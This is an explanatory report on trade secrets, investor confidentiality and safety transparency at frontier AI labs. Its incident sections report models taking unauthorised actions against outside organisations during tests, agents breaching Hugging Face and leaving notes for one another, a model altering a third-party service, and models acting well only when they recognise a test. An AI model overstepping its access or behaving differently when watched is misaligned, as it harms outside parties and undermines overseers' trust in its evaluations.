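# Trade secrets and safety transparency: what AI labs can tell their investors

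## What do AI labs keep secret about safety, and which investors want to know it?

AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Every lab has safety information, which covers how it tests its models, what has gone wrong with them, which safeguards it has built and how well it protects its systems against theft. Labs publish some of this information and keep much of the rest confidential, often on the ground that it contains trade secrets. Investors have reason to ask for more because they have a great deal of money at stake. The Japanese group SoftBank alone has committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026).

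Suppose a venture fund is considering an investment in a lab and asks for the results of the latest dangerous-capability tests, the incident log and the last security review. The lab declines and points the fund to the safety reports on its website.

### What the three documents contain

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by planning a cyberattack or supplying a missing step in making a biological weapon. A full record would give the tasks, the version of the model, the state of its safeguards during the test, the scores and the lab's interpretation of them. Labs publish part of this in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but often in little detail. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI labs, that public information rarely gives the precise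 conditions of a test and usually doesn't let a reader work out whether the lab softened or withheld a bad result.

An incident log records failures and near misses, such as a model permanently deleting a customer's files or an intruder reaching research data. California's SB 53 offers a rough guide to what an entry might look like. The law requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to PolicyRisk's summary, each report gives the date, why the incident counts as critical, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A lab's own log would presumably also cover the cause, the customers affected and the repair.

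A security review examines how the lab guards its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. It also examines how the lab protects research and customer data, and whether an insider or a foreign intelligence service could tamper with a model. A useful review lists weaknesses, including any the lab has not yet fixed.

All of this affects what a stake in the lab is worth. A model that helps a criminal or wrecks a client's data can bring lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, so the lab may have to pay from its own funds. Customers may leave after an incident, and a regulator may fine the lab or restrict a product. Someone who steals the weights gets a model the lab spent heavily to train, and pays only for the break-in. Anthropic acknowledged such dangers in the prospectus for its share offering. *Anthropic’s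 S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages concern risk.

An investor in a careful lab also carries some of the risk that a careless competitor creates. Brundage and colleagues point to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which set back an entire industry. A lab can also lose business by restricting how its models are used, even when nothing has gone wrong. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic is fighting a related Pentagon designation in court, and that one ruling went largely in its favour and a later one went against it.

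### What counts as a trade secret

Under US federal law, nearly any business, scientific or technical information, including methods and procedures, can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), the provision that governs trade-secret theft. First, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Second, the information must have actual or potential value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

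Until 2016 the value test depended on what "the public" knew. Congress then changed "the public" to people who could gain economically from the information, so the test now centres on what a lab's competitors know. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, splits the definition into three steps, treating whether the information is in fact secret separately from whether the owner took reasonable care of it. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are proper means of obtaining the information, so a lab has no claim against a rival that devises the same safety test on its own.

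An owner can share a trade secret without losing its legal protection. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the recipient to pass information on, creates a duty of confidence. Under the statute, a person who learned the secret under such a duty and discloses it without consent commits misappropriation.

Many kinds of safety information can meet both tests. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists model architecture, training data, system prompts (the standing instructions that a lab gives its model), research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a lab has achieved a certain capability may qualify, if the lab keeps it secret and disclosing it would weaken the lab's competitive position. Testing procedures are an obvious candidate. Hattingh imagines a lab with a new and very efficient test that a competitor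 could rebuild just from learning its basic premise. The lab might then leave the whole procedure out of its public report and still comply with a disclosure law.

A bare list of incidents is less clearly a trade secret, because it gives a competitor little to build with. But the statute covers value from "disclosure" as well as from use, and a rival's sales team could certainly use another lab's failures to win customers.

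Such doubts can last for years, because a court often confirms that something is a trade secret only when the parties litigate the point, as Hattingh observes. In one recent case, xAI, the lab founded by Elon Musk, sued to block California's law AB 2013, which requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems. xAI argued that this information was a trade secret. On March 4, 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that the court accepted that datasets, and details about them, could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's pleading too general and abstract to support its claim. According to the legal publication Lawfare, xAI had failed to show that the high-level disclosures threatened any actual secret. xAI appealed and filed its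 opening brief in May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The decision is preliminary and concerns training data rather than safety tests, but it suggests that a lab needs to identify the secret and explain how disclosure at a given level of detail would expose it.

### Four kinds of safety information

The table sorts safety information by level of detail, which also matters to investors. The last column applies the federal definition, based on a reading of the statute's wording rather than on court rulings.

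| Kind | What it covers | Example | Fit with the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | The lab's overall judgement on a risk or a safeguard | The model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons | Usually weak, since a rival can do little with it; news of an unexpected capability may be an exception |
| Test methods and results | Tasks, procedures, test conditions and scores | A cheap new way to detect deception in a model, with the scores | Strong for new methods, less certain for scores alone |
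| Incident details | What happened, the cause, the harm and the repair | The fault that let a model delete a client's files | Mixed: the cause may reveal how a system works, while the bare event reveals little |
| Security arrangements | Controls on weights and data, and known weaknesses | The staff roles with access to the weights | Plausible, and SB 53 also accepts cybersecurity as a separate ground for withholding |

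The fund in the example asked for documents that mix these kinds. A security review might contain one sentence concluding that no critical weakness remains open and forty pages describing security arrangements. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for the results of an outside audit. The lab's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and everyone else would receive a summary or a version from which the lab or the auditor has removed certain passages. Most investors would be in the second group. An investor with a board seat would have access to the full report, at least as a director.

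### Who the investors are

Some investors have much better access to information about a lab than others. A private lab raises money in rounds, and the investors in a round are called a syndicate. The lead investor negotiates the price and terms, usually does most of the checking and sometimes gets a board seat. The other funds buy on much the same terms and often rely on the lead's checks. If the lead has seen the incident log and the other funds have not, they are relying on the lead's judgement of it.

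Each fund gets its money from limited partners, such as pension funds and universities, which leave the management to others. They hear about the lab from the fund manager and seldom from the lab itself. People also invest through special purpose vehicles (SPVs), companies that each pool many people's money to make one investment. The lab's register of shareholders may list only the SPV, even if dozens or hundreds of people have an interest through it, and the lab may not know who they are.

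Strategic investors are companies with a business interest in the lab besides the return on their shares, typically suppliers of cloud computing or chips. They may know a good deal about the lab's operations through that relationship, and they may also compete with it. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and runs Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, describes a separate class of stock without ordinary voting rights, held mostly by strategic business partners. Those shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

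Some large investors in AI labs have public shareholders of their own, so news about a private lab can move public markets. SoftBank's stock, for example, fell by more than 12% in a day in June 2026 after a report that OpenAI would delay its share offering, according to Quartz.

### What changes when a lab lists its shares

A private lab can tell its lead investor a great deal, the rest of the syndicate less, and those who invest through an SPV nothing. It can ask each recipient to sign an NDA. How much an investor learns depends largely on its bargaining power and how much the lab wants its money.

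Listing on a stock exchange replaces much of this bargaining with rules that apply to everyone. The lab must publish a prospectus, the document that a company gives investors when it offers shares to the public, and must then report at regular intervals. Private briefings become harder, because a listed company in the US that gives a shareholder material information, meaning information likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision, must generally tell the whole market too, unless the shareholder agrees to keep it confidential. A shareholder who agrees usually cannot trade until the information is public or out of date. The lab cannot in practice keep information confidential among all its public shareholders, because anyone can buy a share, including a competitor's employee.

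Anthropic has made this transition. It filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026 and applied to trade on Nasdaq under the symbol "ANT". The Associated Press reported the listing on November 19 in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Buyers of its Class A shares get one vote per share, but little power to demand more information. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Anthropic states on the prospectus's cover that no regulator, including the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

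Other labs are at different stages:

- SpaceX, which acquired Musk's AI company earlier in 2026, listed on Nasdaq in June and raised about $75 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*.
- OpenAI said the same month that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for an offering. It had not settled the timing and thought that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, as Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) relates.
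- Google DeepMind has no shares of its own on the market. It belongs to Alphabet, which has been public for years.

These differences affect what shareholders can expect to hear. Anthropic's whole business is AI, while Alphabet and SpaceX have other large businesses. So a safety incident that would be material for a standalone lab may be too small relative to the parent company to be material for it.

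### Investors, regulators and the public

A regulator can also read OpenAI's draft before investors can. Safety information often goes to regulators first too, through channels separate from investor disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models through a confidential channel, according to the copy of the bill posted by the law firm Sidley.

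The public cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, says it must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets or security. CalMatters (2025) reports that even lawmakers may receive copies that omit passages a company characterises as trade secrets.

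Under SB 53, the public gets the lab's published safety documents. The lab may redact these if it justifies the redactions, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and it must keep the unredacted originals for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. These reporting channels do not treat investors differently, so a fund with a billion dollars in a lab has the same access to an incident report in the state's files as any other member of the public.

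Regulators want to know whether the lab has broken a rule or put people in danger, while investors want to know what the danger might cost the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus offers little to people other than investors and calls for a second document on the risks to the public. The two documents would overlap considerably, since harm to the public often leads to lawsuits or lost sales for the company. But if nobody can trace the harm or sue over it, a risk can matter a great deal to the public and barely affect the share price.

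## Why do labs say the details must stay confidential, and do the reasons hold?

The fund that asked for test results, an incident log and a security review would probably hear reasons much like those Anthropic has given publicly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors" and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Compute is the processing power a lab uses to train and run its models.

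The statement covers two reasons, security and competition, and labs can add two more. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, which spoils the test. A lab that shares an internal investigation may also have to hand it over to people who are suing the company.

Anthropic was explaining why it does not publish certain things. A lab that refuses to share such things with an investor who has signed an NDA needs a further argument, because sharing them with that investor does not make them public.

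### Competition

A safety test of a new model also measures how capable the model is. Suppose a lab tests whether an unreleased model can break into a well-defended network without human help, and it succeeds most of the time. A rival that learns the score knows that the capability is achievable and roughly when the lab achieved it. If the lab also discloses the test conditions, the rival learns which tools the model had and how many attempts it needed. Knowing about failed experiments is useful too, since a rival can avoid repeating them. Details of training data would help more directly, because a rival could buy or collect the same kind of data.

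Anthropic has relied on this reason. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI models, quotes the company's explanation that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, gave a parliamentary committee the same explanation in a letter of December 4 and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

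This kind of secrecy may serve the public interest. Anthropic's chief executive has called for labs to slow the pace of development, and sharing information that speeds up other labs would work against that. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counts.

The competition reason is much weaker for models already on sale. A rival can buy access on the day of release and run its own tests, so the lab's published scores only save it some work. Some results are harder for a rival to reproduce, because labs often test a version of the model without its safeguards, which outsiders normally cannot use, and may have better techniques for drawing out what a model can do. But telling an investor how a released model scored on a well-known test reveals little that a rival couldn't find out itself.

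The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* suggests that the two companies thought, at least for a while, that a direct competitor could test their models on acceptable terms. The evidence is modest because the title reports only that they came close to a deal, and a company can test a rival's model without seeing how the rival trained it.

The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), also objected, replying to White the same day that a good case against publishing commercial information "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" and asking for the unredacted report. A venture fund has a weaker claim to the details than a parliamentary committee, but the same reasoning applies. A pension fund doesn't build models, so the lab suffers competitive harm only if the fund passes the details on. A strategic investor such as Google poses a greater risk, because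 its own AI staff could use the details without an outsider noticing any breach.

### Security

Some details of a lab's protections could help people get around them. Labs commonly use a classifier, a separate program that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones, as one layer of protection. Someone who knows what the classifier looks for can try to phrase a request so that it gets through. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the staff roles with access to the model weights to decide whom to approach, and a description of an unfixed flaw is close to a set of instructions for exploiting it.

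Disclosure may also expose other organisations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several cases in which Anthropic's model Claude acted improperly on outside systems. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names because they had asked it to and because it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have.

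This is the most convincing of the four reasons for keeping the details themselves confidential. One careless recipient can cause the harm, and an attacker does not need to be an AI company to use what leaks. Investors also have little use for details such as a classifier's settings.

This reason weakens over time, however. Software companies routinely describe a flaw after repairing it, because the description then helps defenders more than attackers. This practice suits AI models less well, because a trick that gets around a model's safeguards may work again in a slightly different form or on another lab's model. A repair sometimes only makes the attack harder. Labs therefore have reason to describe such tricks only in general terms even after a repair, but this doesn't justify hiding that the lapse occurred.

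The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. Classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered this contractor traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. An attacker can do very little with that fact now, but an investor can learn a good deal from it about how the company checks its own controls.

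Even a one-line conclusion can reveal sensitive information if the lab repeats it on a schedule. Suppose a lab tells its investors every quarter that it has no unfixed critical weaknesses, then one quarter leaves the sentence out. Anyone who sees both reports knows there is something to look for. The lab can avoid this by reporting after a delay, or by reporting how long its repairs usually take.

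### Test integrity

Models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web. If a lab publishes its test questions, they may end up in the training data of a later model, which can then answer from memory. Its score rises even though the trait the test was meant to measure has not changed. A safety test can then overstate or understate the risk. A model may look more capable of harm than it is, or it may recognise a test of its honesty and behave well only because it is being tested.

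Good tests are also expensive. Specialists have to write the questions about biological weapons, for example. Publishing a full set of those questions and answers might be dangerous, so the security reason for confidentiality applies here too.

Investors should want labs to keep test material secret, because a spoiled test is no more useful to them than to the lab. But this secrecy only needs to cover the questions, the answers and perhaps a close description of the scenario, which are a small part of what investors ask for. Disclosing the score, the number of questions, the date, the version of the model, or whether its safeguards were on would not spoil the test. A lab can also show investors a few sample questions and retire them afterwards. And a confidential copy of the material in an investor's files does not enter training data unless somebody puts it online.

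### Legal exposure and the Capital One ruling

After a serious incident, a company usually calls its lawyers, who bring in technical investigators. The investigators need staff to speak frankly, and their report may list every mistake. Customers who then sue can demand documents from the company.

US law offers two main protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice, and a company generally loses it by showing the communication to an outsider. Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. This protection is harder to lose. A company usually keeps it after showing the document to a friendly outsider, but can lose it by showing the document to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it to one.

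Investors are hard to place in this scheme because a fund is on the lab's side until the investment loses value, and then it may sue. A listed company's shareholders are among the people most likely to sue it after bad news. So a lawyer who advises a lab not to give investors an investigation report is giving ordinary, sensible advice.

A company may have to hand over a security firm's report even if its lawyers directed the work. In July 2019 Capital One announced that an intruder had obtained personal data on about 106 million people in the US and Canada. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for help with such incidents. After the breach, its outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services, this time under the lawyers' direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. On May 26, 2020 a federal magistrate judge in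 Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order a month later.

The test was whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report even if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The court concluded that it would have. The work was the same as under the old contract, and Capital One had first paid for it from a retainer it classed as a business expense rather than a legal one. Capital One had also given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accounting firm.

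The court found that the report had never qualified for protection, and treated its wide circulation as evidence that the bank had wanted it for business purposes. People sometimes cite the case as proof that sharing a report forfeits its protection. The court did not find that, but the practical lesson for a lab is much the same, because a report it commissions partly to reassure investors looks like a business document from the start.

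The protection covers documents and communications, though, not the underlying facts. Customers whose files a model deleted can question the lab's engineers under oath about when and how it happened, whatever the lawyers' report contains. So the lab can tell investors what happened, who was harmed and what it repaired, while keeping the investigators' report confidential. Some companies run two inquiries for this purpose. After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target had one team work for the business and another for the lawyers. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the lawyers' material.

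Plaintiffs can obtain and quote a factual summary, and a mistake in it may support a new claim. But a company runs these risks whenever it tells investors anything of substance, including its sales figures.

### Which details would do the harm?

The table applies the four reasons to nine items an investor might request. The entries are judgements about likely harm, and no court or regulator has ruled on them.

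| Item | Reason to withhold it | A less detailed version | Would that avoid the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of serious incidents | Legal exposure; competition, if a rival's sales team uses it | A yearly count under a published definition | Mostly, though plaintiffs and rivals could still quote the count |
| Severity | Legal exposure | A grade on a fixed scale and the type of harm | Mostly |
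| Whether fixed | Security, while the flaw is open | The share of flaws closed and the usual time to repair, after a delay | Yes, in most cases |
| Exploit steps | Security | The general type of flaw, after the repair | Yes |
| Test scores | Competition, chiefly for unreleased models | Whether the model crossed a stated danger threshold | Largely, but a crossing by an unreleased model is news in itself |
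| Test questions | Test integrity; sometimes security | The subject, the number of questions and a few retired samples | Yes |
| Training compute | Competition | A broad range, or the share that goes to each purpose | Probably |
| Security architecture | Security | The result of a review against a named standard | Yes, if the list of weaknesses stays private |
| Name of the evaluator | Usually none | Not needed | There is little harm to avoid |

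For most rows, a lab could disclose a limited version that an investor would still learn something from. Exploit steps, test questions and the full security architecture should stay secret, and investors have the least use for them. Disclosure is harder in rows where the secret is itself the information investors would find useful. For example, both investors and rivals would want to know if a model kept secret by the lab had crossed a threshold for cyberattacks.

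A count of incidents depends on what the lab counts as an incident. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations by two models during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The institute added that the actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. A lab could defensibly report the same events as 19 or as three, so an investor learns little from a count without knowing the definition behind it.

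The word "fixed" needs similar care. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributed two incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the model's behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company described improvements to its containment and monitoring. It can complete and check a change to a test environment, but a tendency in a model may become rarer without going away. An investor would therefore want separate answers on whether the security failure and the model's behaviour have been fixed.

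Labs differ on whether they name their evaluators, with no obvious consequences. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes and three private organisations that had tested its o3 model. The Chinese lab Zhipu AI said it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to identify them. It is hard to see what a rival could do with the names, but an investor can use them to find out whether the evaluators are competent and who pays them.

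These less detailed versions all leave out information an investor may need. Hattingh points out that a high-level description of a test sometimes doesn't convey the risk well enough, and that outsiders may need the underlying data or even the model weights. A grade or a yes-or-no answer leaves out detail that would help a rival, but it also leaves out what an investor would need to check it.

### What labs have published when they chose to

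According to Nolan, Meta in 2026 became the third lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Meta's model gained internet access it should not have had, found a weakness in another company's service and made unauthorised changes there. The published account did not name the service. Meta attributed the error to its testing partner, as Moon (2026) also reported in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. The partner, Irregular, said that it was the same type of configuration mistake Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier and that the model had not escaped from a closed environment.

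OpenAI went further at Black Hat, a large security conference, where two of its researchers explained how AI agents had come to breach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They traced the events back to early May, when agents in a test of an unreleased model ran into difficulties and began to leave notes for one another. The researchers gave this fairly detailed account to a room full of security specialists, even though the competition reason for confidentiality is strongest for unreleased models.

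Anthropic published reports on July 30 and September 9, and an account of less serious cases in October. It sorted the October cases into four categories, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and described the real-world impact as minimal. It also disclosed that some of the sites belonged to US government agencies and that it had notified each agency. An investor could learn from this what kind of problem had occurred and how serious the company thought it was, without learning how to reproduce it.

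So labs can describe serious incidents in useful detail, and have done so. But each of the break-ins affected an outside organisation that might have disclosed it first, so silence was a poor option. Labs face no such pressure over incidents that stay internal. They also chose what to include. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's August report for revealing a lot that the company did not have to disclose. He drew a moderately positive conclusion on the presumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which investors reading the report also have to presume.

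The figures on pretraining loss are a better test of the competition reason, because nobody outside the labs had them. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgency of agreeing on shared safety measures outweighed this.

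Within two days, outsiders had fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra and Denain, 2026). OpenAI's measure had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A competitor could do the same calculation and learn that OpenAI's progress had sped up sharply and when the change began.

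This supports part of the labs' argument about competition, since a short series of numbers did reveal the pace of OpenAI's progress, though not how OpenAI achieved it. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code, so a rival without that sample cannot place its own models exactly on the same scale. On December 4 Anthropic published its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said that labs rarely share this kind of data and that he was sharing similar data in response.

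Anthropic gave compute as an example of commercially sensitive information in its October statement, but in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it published a snapshot of how it divides its compute between purposes. A lab can publish this division while keeping the exact size and design of a training run secret.

It is too early to know whether publishing their loss figures hurt either company. But the episode shows that "commercially sensitive" can describe information that a lab would rather keep private but will share if it gets enough in return. OpenAI wanted common limits on AI development, and got a rival's figures within two weeks. Investors can also offer something in return, such as funding on better terms, though this may not do much to persuade a lab that has more willing investors than it needs.

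### Do labs claim too much?

Hattingh argues that trade-secret law is so broad that it encourages companies to overclaim. A lab can nearly always make some argument that a fact is a trade secret, and until a court tests that argument, the lab loses little by withholding the fact, even when its real motive is to avoid embarrassment. Without a procedure for challenging the claim, the lab alone decides what stays confidential.

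Companies have claimed trade secrecy for the chemicals in fracking fluid, the ingredients of cigarettes, data on the diversity of their workforce and the algorithms that courts use in sentencing. Some of these may well have been valuable secrets, but it is harder to see how workforce data could be one.

Hattingh proposed letting a state's attorney general contest redactions in the safety documents that state bills would require labs to publish. Investors in a private lab have no such official to turn to. If they doubt the lab's reasons for withholding details, they can bargain or decline to invest.

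Labs are most tempted to misuse confidentiality when a trade secret would also reveal a safety problem. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, sought considerable control over what outside evaluators may publish. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. In such a case, a lab may have reason to redact the same information both to protect a trade secret and to hide a risk, and readers who see only the redaction cannot tell which reason was behind it.

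Labs can reasonably reply that they cannot know in advance which detail will help a rival, because they do not know what the rival already has. A remark that means nothing to an investor may give a competitor's researchers the last piece they need. METR, which handles several labs' secrets and has no models of its own to sell, takes this danger seriously. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its staff should avoid saying that a given lab has nothing close to some level of capability. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip, because a listener can work out the rest by exclusion. Hattingh's own example of a test that a competitor could rebuild from its basic premise also supports the labs.

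The reply justifies caution about methods and about unreleased models. It works poorly as a general rule because it would apply to any fact, and labs do not follow it that far, since they publish system cards, risk reports and now loss curves. It is also less plausible for old information and for broad categories. Nobody has explained how a rival would build a better model from the number of serious incidents that a lab had last year. The rival's sales staff might mention the number to customers, but that risk does not usually entitle a company to hide its failures from its owners.

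Labs could reduce some of the disagreement by giving a reason for each item they withhold. In the xAI case, the court wanted the company to show how a high-level disclosure would expose an actual secret, and an investor can reasonably ask for the same. OpenAI told Reuters that it usually removes secret details from evaluators' reports and that the evaluators may say when the cuts were large (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). A lab could similarly give its investors a list of what it left out and why. An investor could then accept security as a reason to withhold exploit steps but dispute competition as a reason to withhold the incident count.

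Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, argued in testimony to Congress that the US government needs to protect the labs' trade secrets and to understand what the labs are building, and that it can do both. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, published her testimony. A government can use security clearances and secure rooms to keep what it learns confidential. Investors have neither, so a lab that wants to satisfy them must find another way to let them rely on facts they cannot see.

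## How likely is it that investors would leak what they are told?

Nobody has measured how often investors leak what an AI lab tells them in confidence, so any figure for the risk is a guess. But contracts show who must keep the information confidential, and press reports show roughly how many investors the labs have. On plausible assumptions, a short summary sent to ten funds will probably stay private for a year, while a detailed report sent to a few hundred investors may well leak.

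### Where a safety report would go

Suppose OpenAI, which is still privately held, gives the lead investor in its next round a report on its tests, incidents and security. The contract between them might resemble NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), a template from the National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body. A large lab can negotiate stricter terms, but the template is a common starting point.

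It entitles larger investors to financial statements and an annual budget. They may also visit the company and question its officers, but the company can refuse them anything it reasonably considers a trade secret or confidential. So the lead investor would get the safety report only if OpenAI chose to provide it.

Every investor that signs the agreement must keep the company's confidential information secret and may use it only to monitor or make decisions about its investment. A fund still deciding whether to invest hasn't signed, so the lab needs a separate NDA with it. After signing, a fund may share the report with several groups, whose duties vary.

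| Recipient | Duty under the template | Has the recipient promised the lab anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead investor and the other funds that sign | Keep it confidential and use it only for the investment | Yes |
| A fund's lawyers, accountants and consultants | The template sets none, though lawyers and accountants have professional duties | Usually not |
| Someone who may buy the fund's shares | Accept the same confidentiality clause first | Yes |
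| Limited partners | The fund must tell them the report is confidential and direct them to keep it so | No |
| People who invest through an SPV that signed | The SPV's manager must tell them the same | No |

Most limited partners sign an NDA with the venture fund, not with the lab. Gelfand (2025) writes in *Shining a Light on Venture Capital’s Secrets Cost Public Investors Billions* that venture firms share a lot of data with their limited partners and require confidentiality in return. If a limited partner such as a pension fund leaked the lab's report, the venture firm could sue for breach of contract, but it might not want to sue a client it hopes will invest in its next fund. The lab would probably have to rely on trade-secret law, so it would first have to show that the report contained a trade secret.

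One of the template's looser options lets a fund share confidential information with prospective limited partners, the people it is trying to win as clients, though NVCA notes that companies may be uncomfortable with that. The clause on possible buyers of the fund's shares does not exclude competitors unless the company adds a ban. Lawyers can also forget to include a restriction. The law firm Stradley describes one such omission that could have let a stockholder share a company's information or use it for another purpose.

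A fund manager would have little reason to forward all twenty pages to limited partners, and would more likely give them a sentence or two in a quarterly letter. The full report might therefore stay with a few people at each fund and their advisers, while its main conclusion reached hundreds of people.

Under the template, investors' information rights end when the company lists its shares, but their duty of confidentiality does not end then. If Anthropic's contracts followed the template, the funds that backed it before November 2026 must still keep what they learned confidential.

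### A simple estimate

Suppose the report has n holders, each with the same chance p of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a given holder doesn't leak it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them do is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Holders (n) | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
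| 50 | 5% | 22% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 300 | 26% | 78% | more than 99% |

The values of p are illustrative. If p is 0.5%, each holder would leak about once in 200 years on average, so 200 such holders would probably produce a leak within a year. Keeping the report for longer raises the risk in the same way as adding holders. Ten holders who keep it for five years give a risk of 22%, the same as fifty holders over one year, although much of the content may be out of date by the end of the five years.

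Real investor groups are of this size. Anthropic had raised money from roughly 300 investors and OpenAI from roughly 230, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article that uses data from the research firm PitchBook. Some of these investors bought their shares from employees or earlier investors and may have no right to information. A single round has fewer investors. Fortune (2025) named twelve firms in one OpenAI round, led by Dragoneer Investment Group and including Sequoia Capital, Blackstone and Fidelity. With p at 0.5%, the yearly risk of a leak is about 6% for those twelve firms and about 68% for all 230 investors.

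Investors clearly don't all have the same p. Dragoneer put $2.8 billion into that round, and OpenAI came to make up about a tenth of its funds, so it would damage its own investment by leaking something harmful. Someone with $50,000 in an SPV has much less at stake. Suppose that 199 holders each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one careless holder has a 20% chance. The total risk is about 34%, and it drops to 18% if the lab leaves out the careless one. A lab can therefore reduce the risk a good deal if it can identify the careless holders and exclude them.

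The holders' risks also aren't independent. Several holders may use the same law firm or store their documents on the same online platform, and the NVCA template lets larger investors ask the company to upload its financial information to one. If the only danger were a break-in at a platform that all 200 holders use, and the chance of a break-in were 0.5% a year, the yearly chance of a leak would also be 0.5% rather than 63%, but a break-in would expose all 200 copies at once. Other shared causes raise the risk for every holder, such as a share sale that prompts reporters to call every investor in the same week.

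Another weakness of the formula is that it treats all leaks alike. An investor who gives a rival the method behind a new test could do far more damage than one who tells a journalist that a lab had four serious incidents, and the leak to the rival might never be discovered. The value of p also depends on what the investor is told. Few investors would understand a classifier's settings or want to repeat them, but news of a serious break-in is easy to remember and interesting to tell.

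### Investors who also own rivals

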